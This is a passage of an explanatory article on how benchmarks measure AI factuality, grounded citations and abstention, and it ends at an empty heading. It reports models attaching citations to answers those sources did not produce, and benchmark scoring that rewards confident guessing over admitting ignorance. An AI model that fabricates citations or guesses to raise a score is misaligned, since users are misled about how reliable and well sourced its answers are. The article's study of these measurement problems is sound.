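# Evaluating whether AI systems are weakly grounded: benchmarks for factuality, faithfulness and verifiable support

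## What "grounded", "faithful" and "answerable" mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. The chatbots answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose. Some of their answers are false, and others are true but not based on any source a reader could look up. Researchers call invented or unsupported content "hallucination" and have built many benchmarks to detect it. Each benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers.

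A system is weakly grounded if its claims often lack evidence that a user could trace and check, even if they read well. Whether a benchmark detects this depends on what it counts, and the terminology is inconsistent. According to definitions collected by arc42, a project that documents software architecture, Microsoft and Google use "groundedness" for agreement between an answer and the source material, while Amazon calls a very similar measure "faithfulness". Researchers who study explanations use "faithfulness" to mean something else.

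### Four questions about one answer

A claim is one statement in an answer that someone could check. It is factual if it is true, and grounded if a stated body of evidence, such as a page the system cites, supports it. The reasons or sources a model gives are faithful if they are the ones that produced the answer. A claim is answerable if the user can find out what it is based on, what would show it to be wrong, and whether the system would then revise it.

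An invented case shows how far these can drift apart. A tenant in an imaginary country asks a chatbot how to get a deposit back. The chatbot searches the web, finds a leaflet from a tenants' charity, and replies:

> You have 60 days after moving out to claim your deposit. If you win, the court can order your landlord to pay you twice the amount. You do not need to send a written demand first.

The first two sentences end in a link to the leaflet, which contains both rules. But the leaflet is five years old, and parliament has since cut the deadline to 30 days. The other two statements are legally correct, though the leaflet doesn't mention written demands. If an engineer deletes the leaflet from the search results and runs the question again, the 60-day figure disappears, but the sentence about double payment comes back word for word because the model learned that rule in training.

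| Claim | Is it true? | Does the leaflet support it? | Did the leaflet produce it? | Can the tenant check and contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day deadline | No | Yes | Yes | Yes: the leaflet shows its date, and the chatbot corrects itself when the tenant pastes in the new law |
| Double payment | Yes | Yes | No | In part: the tenant can check the rule but not where the chatbot got it |
| No written demand | Yes | No | No | No: there is no source, and the chatbot meets every question by repeating the claim |

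The sentence that could cost the tenant the deposit is also the best documented of the three. The sentence about double payment is flawless for this tenant, but the chatbot didn't base it on the leaflet it links to. If the rule changed and the charity updated the leaflet, the chatbot could go on giving the old rule with the link beside it. The sentence about written demands is true, but even a careful reader cannot tell it from a guess.

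### Support, truth and origin

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines support in a way that a person can apply by hand. A statement *s* is attributable to a set of passages *P* if an ordinary hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The statement must first make sense on its own, so in the paper's example a grader has to expand a chatbot's reply that "he was 25 years old" into "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The source passage gives Harrison's date of birth and the month of the album's release, but not his age, so the hearer has to calculate it and assume that "his album" means Harrison's. Even a yes-or-no judgement of support therefore leaves room for disagreement about how much inference to allow, and some tests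 use finer grades.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately kept truth out of the definition. They wrote that getting from support to factuality requires a separate judgement of the source's quality. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) describes a case from February 2025 in which Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers as fact, and cited the story. The claim passes the test because, according to the story, microscopic bees do power computers.

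Origin is harder to establish, because two answers with different origins can be identical. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for Germany's capital, answers "Berlin", and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then attached a matching document, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The paper defines a citation as faithful if the document is among those the system retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. The last two conditions are distinct because a model can draw a claim from a page but misread it, in which case the citation correctly identifies the claim's source but the source doesn't support the claim.

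In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a working model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of its answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, left the Ledger article unchanged, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead. The summary was very unlikely to be the source of the answer, since the model had given that answer before the summary was edited. The experiment doesn't show whether the answer came from the Ledger article or from training.

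The same gap exists for explanations in general. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish how convincing an explanation is to people (its plausibility) from how accurately it reflects the model's actual process (its faithfulness). They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached the prediction. Such an explanation may be worse than none. They also argue that people cannot grade faithfulness by reading an explanation, because if they understood the model's process they would not need one. Testing faithfulness requires intervening on the system, as the engineer did with the leaflet.

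### The working vocabulary of the tests

In closed-book answering, a system answers from what it learned in training, without documents or search. A closed-book test can measure whether an answer is true, but it can measure support only if the answer cites evidence. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. The tenancy chatbot uses RAG. Retrieval gives the model something to cite, but the model can still answer from its training, as the double-payment rule shows.

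Human graders are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a second language model, called a judge model, to grade answers. The judge model receives the answer, usually with a reference answer or a source document, and returns a verdict. Any mistakes it makes in grading make the score less accurate.

Precision is the share of what a system produced that is right. Recall is the share of what it should have produced that it did produce. If an answer makes 10 claims, 8 of them correct, and a complete answer would contain 20 facts, of which those 8 are some, then precision is 8/10 and recall is 8/20. F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean:

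F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here that comes to 0.53, below the plain average of 0.6, because the harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower figure. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) connects the trade-off with a distinction from epistemology between error (having false beliefs) and ignorance (lacking true ones). Tuning a system for precision protects its users from error but may leave them ignorant.

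Precision and recall measure something different when applied to citations. Wallat and colleagues describe citation precision as the average correctness of the citations, and citation recall as the share of all statements that carry an accurate one. The tenancy answer has two citations and the leaflet supports both claims, so its citation precision is 1. Two of its three statements have accurate citations, so its citation recall is 2/3. Its F1 is therefore 0.8, even though the answer would make the tenant miss the deadline.

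A hallucination rate is the share of outputs that a grader counts as false or unsupported, but benchmarks use different denominators, such as the number of claims or the number of answers. One of the three claims in the tenancy answer is false, so the rate is 33% if each claim is counted separately and 100% if any false claim makes the whole answer count as false.

### Coherence and answerability

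The wording of the contrast between coherence and answerability comes from a short 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site. The post drew little discussion and contains no data. It uses "coherence" to mean fluency, plausibility, internal consistency and the feeling that an answer is complete. Its concern is that AI systems are becoming very good at coherence while staying weakly answerable, so that people trust them and stop checking (there is experimental work on whether readers do). The post proposes four questions to ask about any answer: what would show that it is wrong, who bears the consequences if it is wrong, what would make the system revise it, and what evidence outside the system's own fluency supports it.

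Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) describe much the same problem in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They coined the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which linguistic plausibility replaces evaluation and users feel they know something without having done the work of judging it. They tie this to a much stronger thesis, that language models form no beliefs or models of the world at all. The diagnosis doesn't depend on that thesis, because a system with an excellent model of the world could still give answers that nobody can check. The forum post *Coherence without contact* takes a related but looser approach, proposing an "answerability audit" for institutions and personal relationships as well as AI. Its six items include whether a system revises or retaliates when someone contradicts it, and whether people can leave without punishment. The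 audit is so broad that it is hard to see how anyone would score it.

Philosophers have worked out more carefully what a speaker takes on by asserting something. *Commitment Accounts of Assertion* (Shapiro, 2018) compares two kinds of answer. For Charles Sanders Peirce, asserting is like signing an affidavit, because the speaker accepts a penalty, even if only a loss of reputation, if the statement proves untrue. For Robert Brandom, the speaker takes on a duty to justify the claim when challenged and also licenses others to rely on it. A speaker may accept Peirce's penalty without taking on Brandom's duty. In Shapiro's example, a detective declares that he will eat his hat if Smith turns out not to be guilty, yet it is not clear that he owes anyone his reasons. A company that paid compensation for every chatbot error would be in a similar position, since the payments would not help users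 find out what an answer was based on.

MacFarlane (2005), in *Making Sense of Relative Truth*, lists three commitments that an assertion might carry: to withdraw it if someone shows it to be untrue, to justify it if properly challenged, and to accept responsibility if others act on it and it proves untrue. These correspond closely to the forum post's questions about revision, independent trace and who bears the consequences of errors. MacFarlane thinks everyone should accept the commitment to withdraw. He is less sure about justification, because people often still treat someone as making an assertion even when that person can't answer good objections. He suspects that philosophers have generalised from seminars. If he is right, full answerability is a stricter standard for chatbots than the one people apply to each other in ordinary conversation. That may still be reasonable, because a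 chatbot's user often has only the text to judge by, without the track record a friend would have.

Researchers disagree about whether chatbots assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, hold that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and that others must be able to sanction it. They argue that models tuned for groundedness may meet the first requirement but not the second. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find strong reasons on both sides. The tenant needs grounds and a correction whichever view is right.

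"Answerable" has an unrelated technical sense in question-answering research, where a question is answerable if the text at hand contains an answer. If it doesn't, the model should abstain, either by declining to answer or by admitting that it doesn't know. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt, for instance, told their models to reply "I don't know" when the passages were insufficient. A model could abstain exactly when it should and still be weakly answerable in the forum post's sense, if nobody could trace or contest the answers it did give.

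### What a benchmark could measure

The independent trace is the easiest part to test. Clark and colleagues describe a chain that runs from the question to the response, its citations, the evidence in the sources, and then validation by the user. The chain breaks if the source does not exist, the user cannot open it, or it does not support the claim, and a tester can check for each of these failures. Validation is harder to benchmark because it depends on the reader. For example, a tenancy lawyer can confirm in a minute a claim that might take the tenant an afternoon to check.

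Testers can also check whether a system revises its claims, by showing it good evidence against a false claim and recording whether it withdraws the claim. The same test has to include groundless objections to true claims, or a system that gives in to every objection would get full marks. A user can always ask a chatbot a follow-up question, so *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an online essay, goes too far when it says flatly that such text is not open to inquiry. But the user can't assume that the reply reveals anything about how the system produced its earlier answer.

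A tester can ask the system what finding would show a claim wrong, then have experts judge whether that finding would refute it. A stricter test would also present the finding to the system and check whether it changes its answer, since a model can state a condition for changing its answer and then fail to apply it.

The mismatch between confident style and thin evidence can be partly measured. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compares the density of rhetorical devices in a text with the density of wording that ties claims to evidence, such as "some studies suggest". Because this method only measures wording, it cannot show that the studies exist.

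Who pays for a system's mistake depends on contracts, law and circumstance, not on anything the system writes. When Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares, a case Shao also mentions, a legal ruling settled the dispute (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). A benchmark could have marked the chatbot's statement as false, but it could not have determined whether the customer or the airline should bear the loss.

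## Short factual questions and the choice to decline

The simplest way to test whether a model's answers are true is to ask it for one fact. The question "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" has a single right answer, Michio Sugeno, and a grader only has to compare names. Most tests of this kind are closed-book. A model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly or decline, and models' rankings depend heavily on how the benchmark scores wrong answers and declined questions.

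### From a question to a score

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. Human trainers wrote each question to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time. For example, a question about where Barack and Michelle Obama met had to ask for the city or the company, because "Chicago" and "Sidley & Austin" are both right. The trainer supplied a web page that supported the answer. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed. To make the set hard, OpenAI also required that at least one of four answers from its own models be wrong.

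As a check, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions and matched the reference answer on 94.4% of them. After reading the mismatches, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. Some had two right answers. For instance, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

A judge model compares each response with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is incorrect because the claim about van Dijk is false, even though it is hedged. A reply that tells the user to browse the internet counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed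 with the judge model on two.

If *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones and *n* the number not attempted, SimpleQA reports the share of all questions answered correctly, c/(c + i + n), and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, c/(c + i). These resemble recall and precision, and their harmonic mean gives a single F-score:

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

In the original tests, GPT-4o scored 38.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.0%. But GPT-4o declined 1% of the questions and got 60.8% wrong, while Claude declined 35% and got 36.1% wrong.

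### Later question sets

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found many problems with SimpleQA, which had, for example, 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They removed near-duplicates, questions with conflicting sources and questions based on pages whose publishers restrict AI crawlers, and kept the harder questions where they had a choice, which left 1,000 questions. They also rewrote many numerical answers as ranges. The original grader rejected 8,333 as the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 because the reference answer was 8,282, but the new one accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

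Haas and colleagues also changed how the grader treats a response that lists several possible answers without choosing one. Such a response could count as incorrect under the original instructions, but now counts as not attempted. A model's error rate can therefore be lower under the new instructions even if its responses are the same.

Four of their results show how much a single score can leave out. The share of wrong answers is calculated here from the published accuracy and attempt rates.

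| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 24.6 |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% | 23.4 |

The model o4-mini scores almost six points higher than GPT-5 Mini on accuracy, but it also gives more than three times as many wrong answers. Models with search tools scored nearly perfectly, so the benchmark is only informative about recall from training.

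Google's FACTS suite tests recall and search separately. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, built the recall test, FACTS Parametric, from 2,104 questions that reflect what users want to know. Some read like search queries ("kevin abstract hometown"). Every answer must appear in Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in training data, so a wrong answer is more likely to mean that the model failed to recall a fact than that it never encountered it. Three human annotators checked each question and answer.

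The main score is accuracy, reported alongside the rate of declining. OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of questions correctly and declined to answer 1.9%, while GPT-5 answered 55.7% correctly and declined 13.3%. o3 ranks higher on accuracy, but it answered about 41% of all questions wrongly, compared with about 31% for GPT-5. Among the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 was right 64.3% of the time and o3 58.2%.

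FACTS Search has 1,884 questions, and every model uses the same search engine. Many questions need several steps, such as finding the sum of the birth years of three boxers whom the model must first identify from their Olympic records (the answer is 5821). Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 83.8%, against 73.2% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Claude declined more often, but the answers it gave were right slightly more often (88.2% against 87.6%). The models could cite the web pages they find, but the judge model receives only the question, the response and the reference answer. It would give full marks to "5821" with no citation or with a link to an irrelevant page.

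Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, created *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) to test models with questions closer to professional work than to trivia. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

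The judge model has a fourth grade, partially correct, for answers at the wrong level of detail. If the heating value of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. Writing *p* for partially correct answers and *a* for abstentions, the net score is:

Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The benchmark's score runs from −100 to 100. A model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, or if it declines every question. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged that a model that refused every question would have come fourth.

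### One set of answers, three error rates

Besides the net score, AA-Omniscience reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct:

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

This denominator leaves out the right answers, which makes the figure easy to misread. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong and declines 10, while model B gets 20 right and 40 wrong and declines 40.

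| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 30/100 = 30% | 40/100 = 40% |
| questions attempted | 30/90 = 33% | 40/60 = 67% |
| responses that were not correct | 30/40 = 75% | 40/80 = 50% |

Model B gives more wrong answers, and each answer it gives is twice as likely to be wrong. Yet model A has the higher hallucination rate under the AA-Omniscience definition, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. This rate measures restraint and is a poor guide to how likely a given answer is to be false.

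The same thing happened with real models. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, and an accuracy of 16%. It gave wrong answers to 26% of the remaining 84% of questions, or about 22% of all questions, so it was wrong more often than it was right. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions.

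### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model whose answer has probability *q* of being right can expect this score from answering:

q − (1 − q) × L

Answering beats declining when the expected score is above zero, which happens when q is greater than L/(1 + L). If this threshold is *t*, the penalty is L = t/(1 − t), so a benchmark designer can choose the confidence below which a model should decline and calculate the penalty for a wrong answer.

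| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

Plain accuracy (top row) deducts nothing for a wrong answer, so any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score. The AA-Omniscience net score deducts one point for a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only above 50% confidence. At 60% confidence, answering gains an average of 0.2 points with a one-point penalty and loses an average of 0.6 with a three-point penalty.

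The F-score also encourages guessing. Wei and colleagues warned that answering always raises a model's expected score when its chance of being right is above one half. The actual threshold is lower. Suppose a model has one question left, which it would answer correctly with probability *q*. Let *c*, *i* and *n* be the numbers of correct, incorrect and declined responses to the other questions, and let M = 2c + 2i + n + 1. Declining the last question gives a score of 2c/M, and answering it gives an expected score of (2c + 2q)/(M + 1). Answering is better whenever q is greater than c/M, which is half the score the model would get by declining. A model with an F-score of about 38%, like GPT-4o in 2024, would therefore gain from any guess with better than a 19% chance of being right.

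### Do the tests cause the guessing?

Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out the F-score's weakness to the SimpleQA team. He and three colleagues later developed a broader argument about why models confidently state falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces these errors to two stages of development.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate the patterns of a huge body of text. The paper relates the errors a model generates to the errors it would make in a sorting task. Mix true statements from the training text with an equal number of random plausible falsehoods, then use the model to sort them by labelling a statement valid if the model assigns it a probability above a certain threshold. If the model sorts badly, it must also generate falsehoods:

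error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text. Both corrections are small in the cases that matter, because a person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong dates, and pretraining pushes δ towards zero. When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model can't tell true statements from false ones unless it has seen the facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

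Later training could teach the model to decline in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way benchmarks are scored discourages this. They compare models to students who bluff in an exam that gives no marks for a blank. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. They think adding a few specialised hallucination tests would not help much while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. They propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in each question, so that a model can adjust its caution accordingly.

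*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tested this proposal on all of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It used a safeguard in which a model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. With no scoring rule in the prompt, the safeguard lowered Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Judging by the scores with a one-point penalty, it also cut wrong answers from about 28% to about 9%. GPT-5 showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 49% to 42% and wrong answers from about 44% to about 14%.

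When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The zero-penalty result is weaker evidence because the researchers changed the procedure so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points even though the prompt stated the scoring rule, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

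The mathematical argument that accuracy scoring rewards guessing is hard to dispute, but it is less certain that scoring explains how models behave. Developers compete on the same leaderboards, yet Claude Opus 4 declined 64.5% of the questions on SimpleQA Verified and Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 1.1%. Developers can evidently still choose a much more cautious model under accuracy scoring, even if it lowers their ranking. The *Nature* experiment shows that a different scoring rule would favour one safeguard, but not that developers would train more cautious models if leaderboards adopted that rule.

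Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be. A good assistant must work out that a mistake about a lift's weight limit matters more than a mistake about an acronym, and a test that states the penalty does not measure that ability. There is also no agreed penalty for an error. Jackson and colleagues, who accept the case against accuracy scoring, suggest that a later version of their benchmark might deduct half a point instead of a whole one, partly because the full penalty is too favourable to a model that refuses everything. Deducting half a point would lower the guessing threshold from 50% to 33%.

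Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy scoring will go on favouring guesses even as models learn more and search better, because some questions, such as those about unlisted birthdays, will always lack an available answer. They also argue that hallucination is not inevitable, since a program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be of little use.

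### Questions that have no answer

The benchmarks described so far contain only questions with a known answer, because their builders remove the rest. Declining can therefore save a model from a penalty, but it is never the best possible response. Outside a benchmark, declining is often the best response, because users ask about things nobody knows, build false assumptions into their questions or leave out a detail that the answer depends on. AbstentionBench (2025) collects such questions to test whether models decline to answer them.

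*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) included some questions that lacked the information needed to tell which person or thing they were about. The models either asked for clarification or tried to answer. They attempted 471 of these questions, but first mentioned the gap or said which person or thing they had assumed in only 27 cases (5.7%). Of the answers they gave, 52% were wrong. This analysis was exploratory and used an automated search for particular phrases, so it may have missed some unusual wording.

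The same study tested whether models sound less sure when they are wrong. Across all questions, models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged answers. But hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect separation. Models hedged wrong answers about as often when the question had missing details (27.3%) as when it was complete (22.3%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

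These figures help show how much a user can learn from how often a model declines to answer. A model that declines often avoids some bad guesses, but most of the ones it still makes read like everything else it writes.

### Scores in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The leading scores on its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in autumn 2026 were still far above those at launch. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%.

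The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.1 must have answered 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's figures take one more step. Its hallucination rate was 11%, which gives two equations:

c − i = 54

i = 0.11 × (100 − c)

Carbon's results work out to about 59% right and just under 5% wrong. It gave the correct answer less often than Fable but made less than a quarter as many mistakes. It declined or only partly answered about 37% of the questions, compared with 10% for Fable.

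Which model did better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With these answers, Fable 5.1 scores higher if the penalty is below about 0.54 points, which corresponds to a guessing threshold of about 35%, and Carbon scores higher if it is above that. At a penalty of 3 points, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. These are only estimates of results under another rule, because a model might decline more often if the prompt stated a heavier penalty. The AA-Omniscience prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better.

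The best net score rose from 4.8 to 54 within a year. Models may be declining more because benchmarks penalize errors, but the rise is equally consistent with models knowing more, since the best accuracy also rose, from 39% to 68% on a harder set of questions. Carbon's low error count shows that a model can know a lot and still decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. Not every knowledgeable model does this, since Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer about 69% of the time when it failed to give the right one.

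### A right answer with nothing to check

Excluding partial answers, about 24% of the answers Fable 5.1 gave were wrong, compared with about 7% of Carbon's. These averages are a reason to trust Carbon more than Fable 5.1 on questions like those in the test, but they do not help a user decide whether a particular answer is wrong.

A short-answer test cannot detect this problem because it gives no credit for evidence. The tenancy chatbot's unsourced sentence about written demands would have earned full marks. Human trainers had to supply a supporting web page for each answer in SimpleQA, but the model being tested does not have to cite a source. The AA-Omniscience prompt asks for just the answer, with no explanation. A model could score 100 on it and still be weakly grounded, with every answer true but none traceable to a source.

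## Splitting a long answer into claims and scoring them

Most chatbot answers are longer than a name or a date, and a long answer is rarely all right or all wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. They proposed breaking an answer into short statements with one piece of information each, checking every statement against a chosen source, and reporting the share that the source supports:

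FActScore = S / T

Here *S* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the number of claims in the answer. A model's score is the average over the answers it gives, so refusals don't count.

The formula gives every claim equal weight. It also assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself and that nobody would dispute whether it supports a claim. Min and colleagues chose to check biographies against Wikipedia because they come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Human graders checked biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%.

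Despite its name, FActScore measures groundedness, using Wikipedia as the evidence. The tester looks for that evidence, so a biography that cites nothing can score 100%. PerplexityAI cited sources, but citations appeared in 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so the presence of a citation was almost useless for judging whether Wikipedia supported a sentence.

### From an answer to a score

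These methods select the sentences worth checking, split them into claims that make sense alone, find evidence for each claim, label it, and combine the labels into a score. FActScore handled several of these steps crudely. It skipped selection and left references such as pronouns unresolved, so a claim might say that Taylor Hackford directed "the film" without naming the film. It also checked claims against only one Wikipedia page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly named the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. The claim counted as unsupported because the director's name is on the film's page and not on Flaherty's.

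Jerry Wei and colleagues extended the approach beyond biographies in 2024 with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, and an automatic grader called SAFE. In SAFE, a language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites each so that it stands alone, and drops those irrelevant to the prompt. For each remaining claim, it runs five Google searches in sequence, using the top three results from each to improve the next query. It then decides whether the results support the claim.

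Zhao and colleagues compared the graders with human judgements of 786 claims. SAFE agreed with the human majority on 84.5% of them and FActScore on 70.0%, but SAFE took almost 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer. Their own grader checks Wikipedia first and makes a single Google search only if Wikipedia doesn't support the claim. It reached 89.3% agreement, took about 7 minutes and cost $0.07 per answer.

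LongFact also changed the last step. Its score, F1 at K (written F1@K), is the harmonic mean of precision, S / T, and a form of recall in which an answer earns full marks once it contains *K* supported claims:

R = min(S / K, 1)

The score is zero if no claim is supported. Suppose an answer makes 60 claims and 54 are supported, giving a precision of 0.9. With K = 64, recall is 0.84 and F1@K is 0.87. With K = 178, recall is 0.30 and F1@K is 0.45. LongFact reported results for both values of K. GPT-4 Turbo, which had the highest scores, got 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178, according to *HalluLens* (2025). Its answers were the same in both cases, and only the number of supported claims expected of a good answer changed.

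### What later methods corrected

Much of a long answer is advice, opinion or illustration, which no search can confirm. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) showed that SAFE still extracted such material, including a remark that the pigment betacyanin is like a superhero cape. SAFE also split sentences too finely, turning one into a series of claims that began with Longwood House being a place and ended with it being one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world.

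VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as descriptions of a single event or state, with any details of time and place needed to identify it. The model that extracts the claims also receives the neighbouring sentences, so it can replace pronouns with names. VeriScore then submits each claim to Google as a query, and a second model reads up to ten results. VeriScore keeps F1@K but sets *K* separately for each kind of task, as the median number of claims in the tested models' answers.

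Human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements. Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance filter to save time and money, though it might have removed some of the material the raters disliked. They also criticised the filter for discarding claims worth checking.

VeriScore labels each claim supported or unsupported, and "unsupported" covers both claims that the search results contradict and claims they leave inconclusive. When human annotators judged 320 claims against search results, they found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. A claim that lowers a model's score is therefore far more likely to be inconclusive than contradicted. Counting inconclusive claims against a model is a weakness in a test of truth and more defensible in a test of grounding, though even there a poor search can make a well-documented claim look unsupported.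 HalluHard, a newer benchmark, checks claims against the full text of sources because search snippets often leave out the relevant passage.

Claimify, from Microsoft Research, does more to establish what a sentence means before splitting it. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supported government regulations. If a splitter reduces this to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find that he opposes regulation in healthcare and mark the claim false. Claimify first removes the unverifiable parts of a sentence, then looks for ambiguity, and drops the sentence if the context doesn't resolve it. It then splits what remains into claims, adding any inferred context in square brackets.

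Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extraction methods on answers from Microsoft Copilot:

| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable details captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |

VeriScore extracts claims selectively, and it missed almost half of the details that a checker could have verified. DnD, which splits sentences and adds context in a single step, captured the most details, but about one in nine of its claims didn't follow from the text, so a model graded with it could lose marks for things it never wrote. Claimify's good result deserves some caution because Metropolitansky and Larson designed both Claimify and the test. Their dual role is less likely to explain the spread in the number of claims that the methods extracted.

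More recent work mostly tries to make the procedure more efficient or to keep small claims from losing their context. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches for an average answer of 14 sentences. FaStFact, as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips the search when its model's confidence is already high. *TriQua* (2026) keeps qualifiers attached to a simple core statement. None of these has clearly replaced VeriScore, which *Only Say What You Know* (May 2026) still used as its main measure, run with GPT-5.

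### One sentence, two scores

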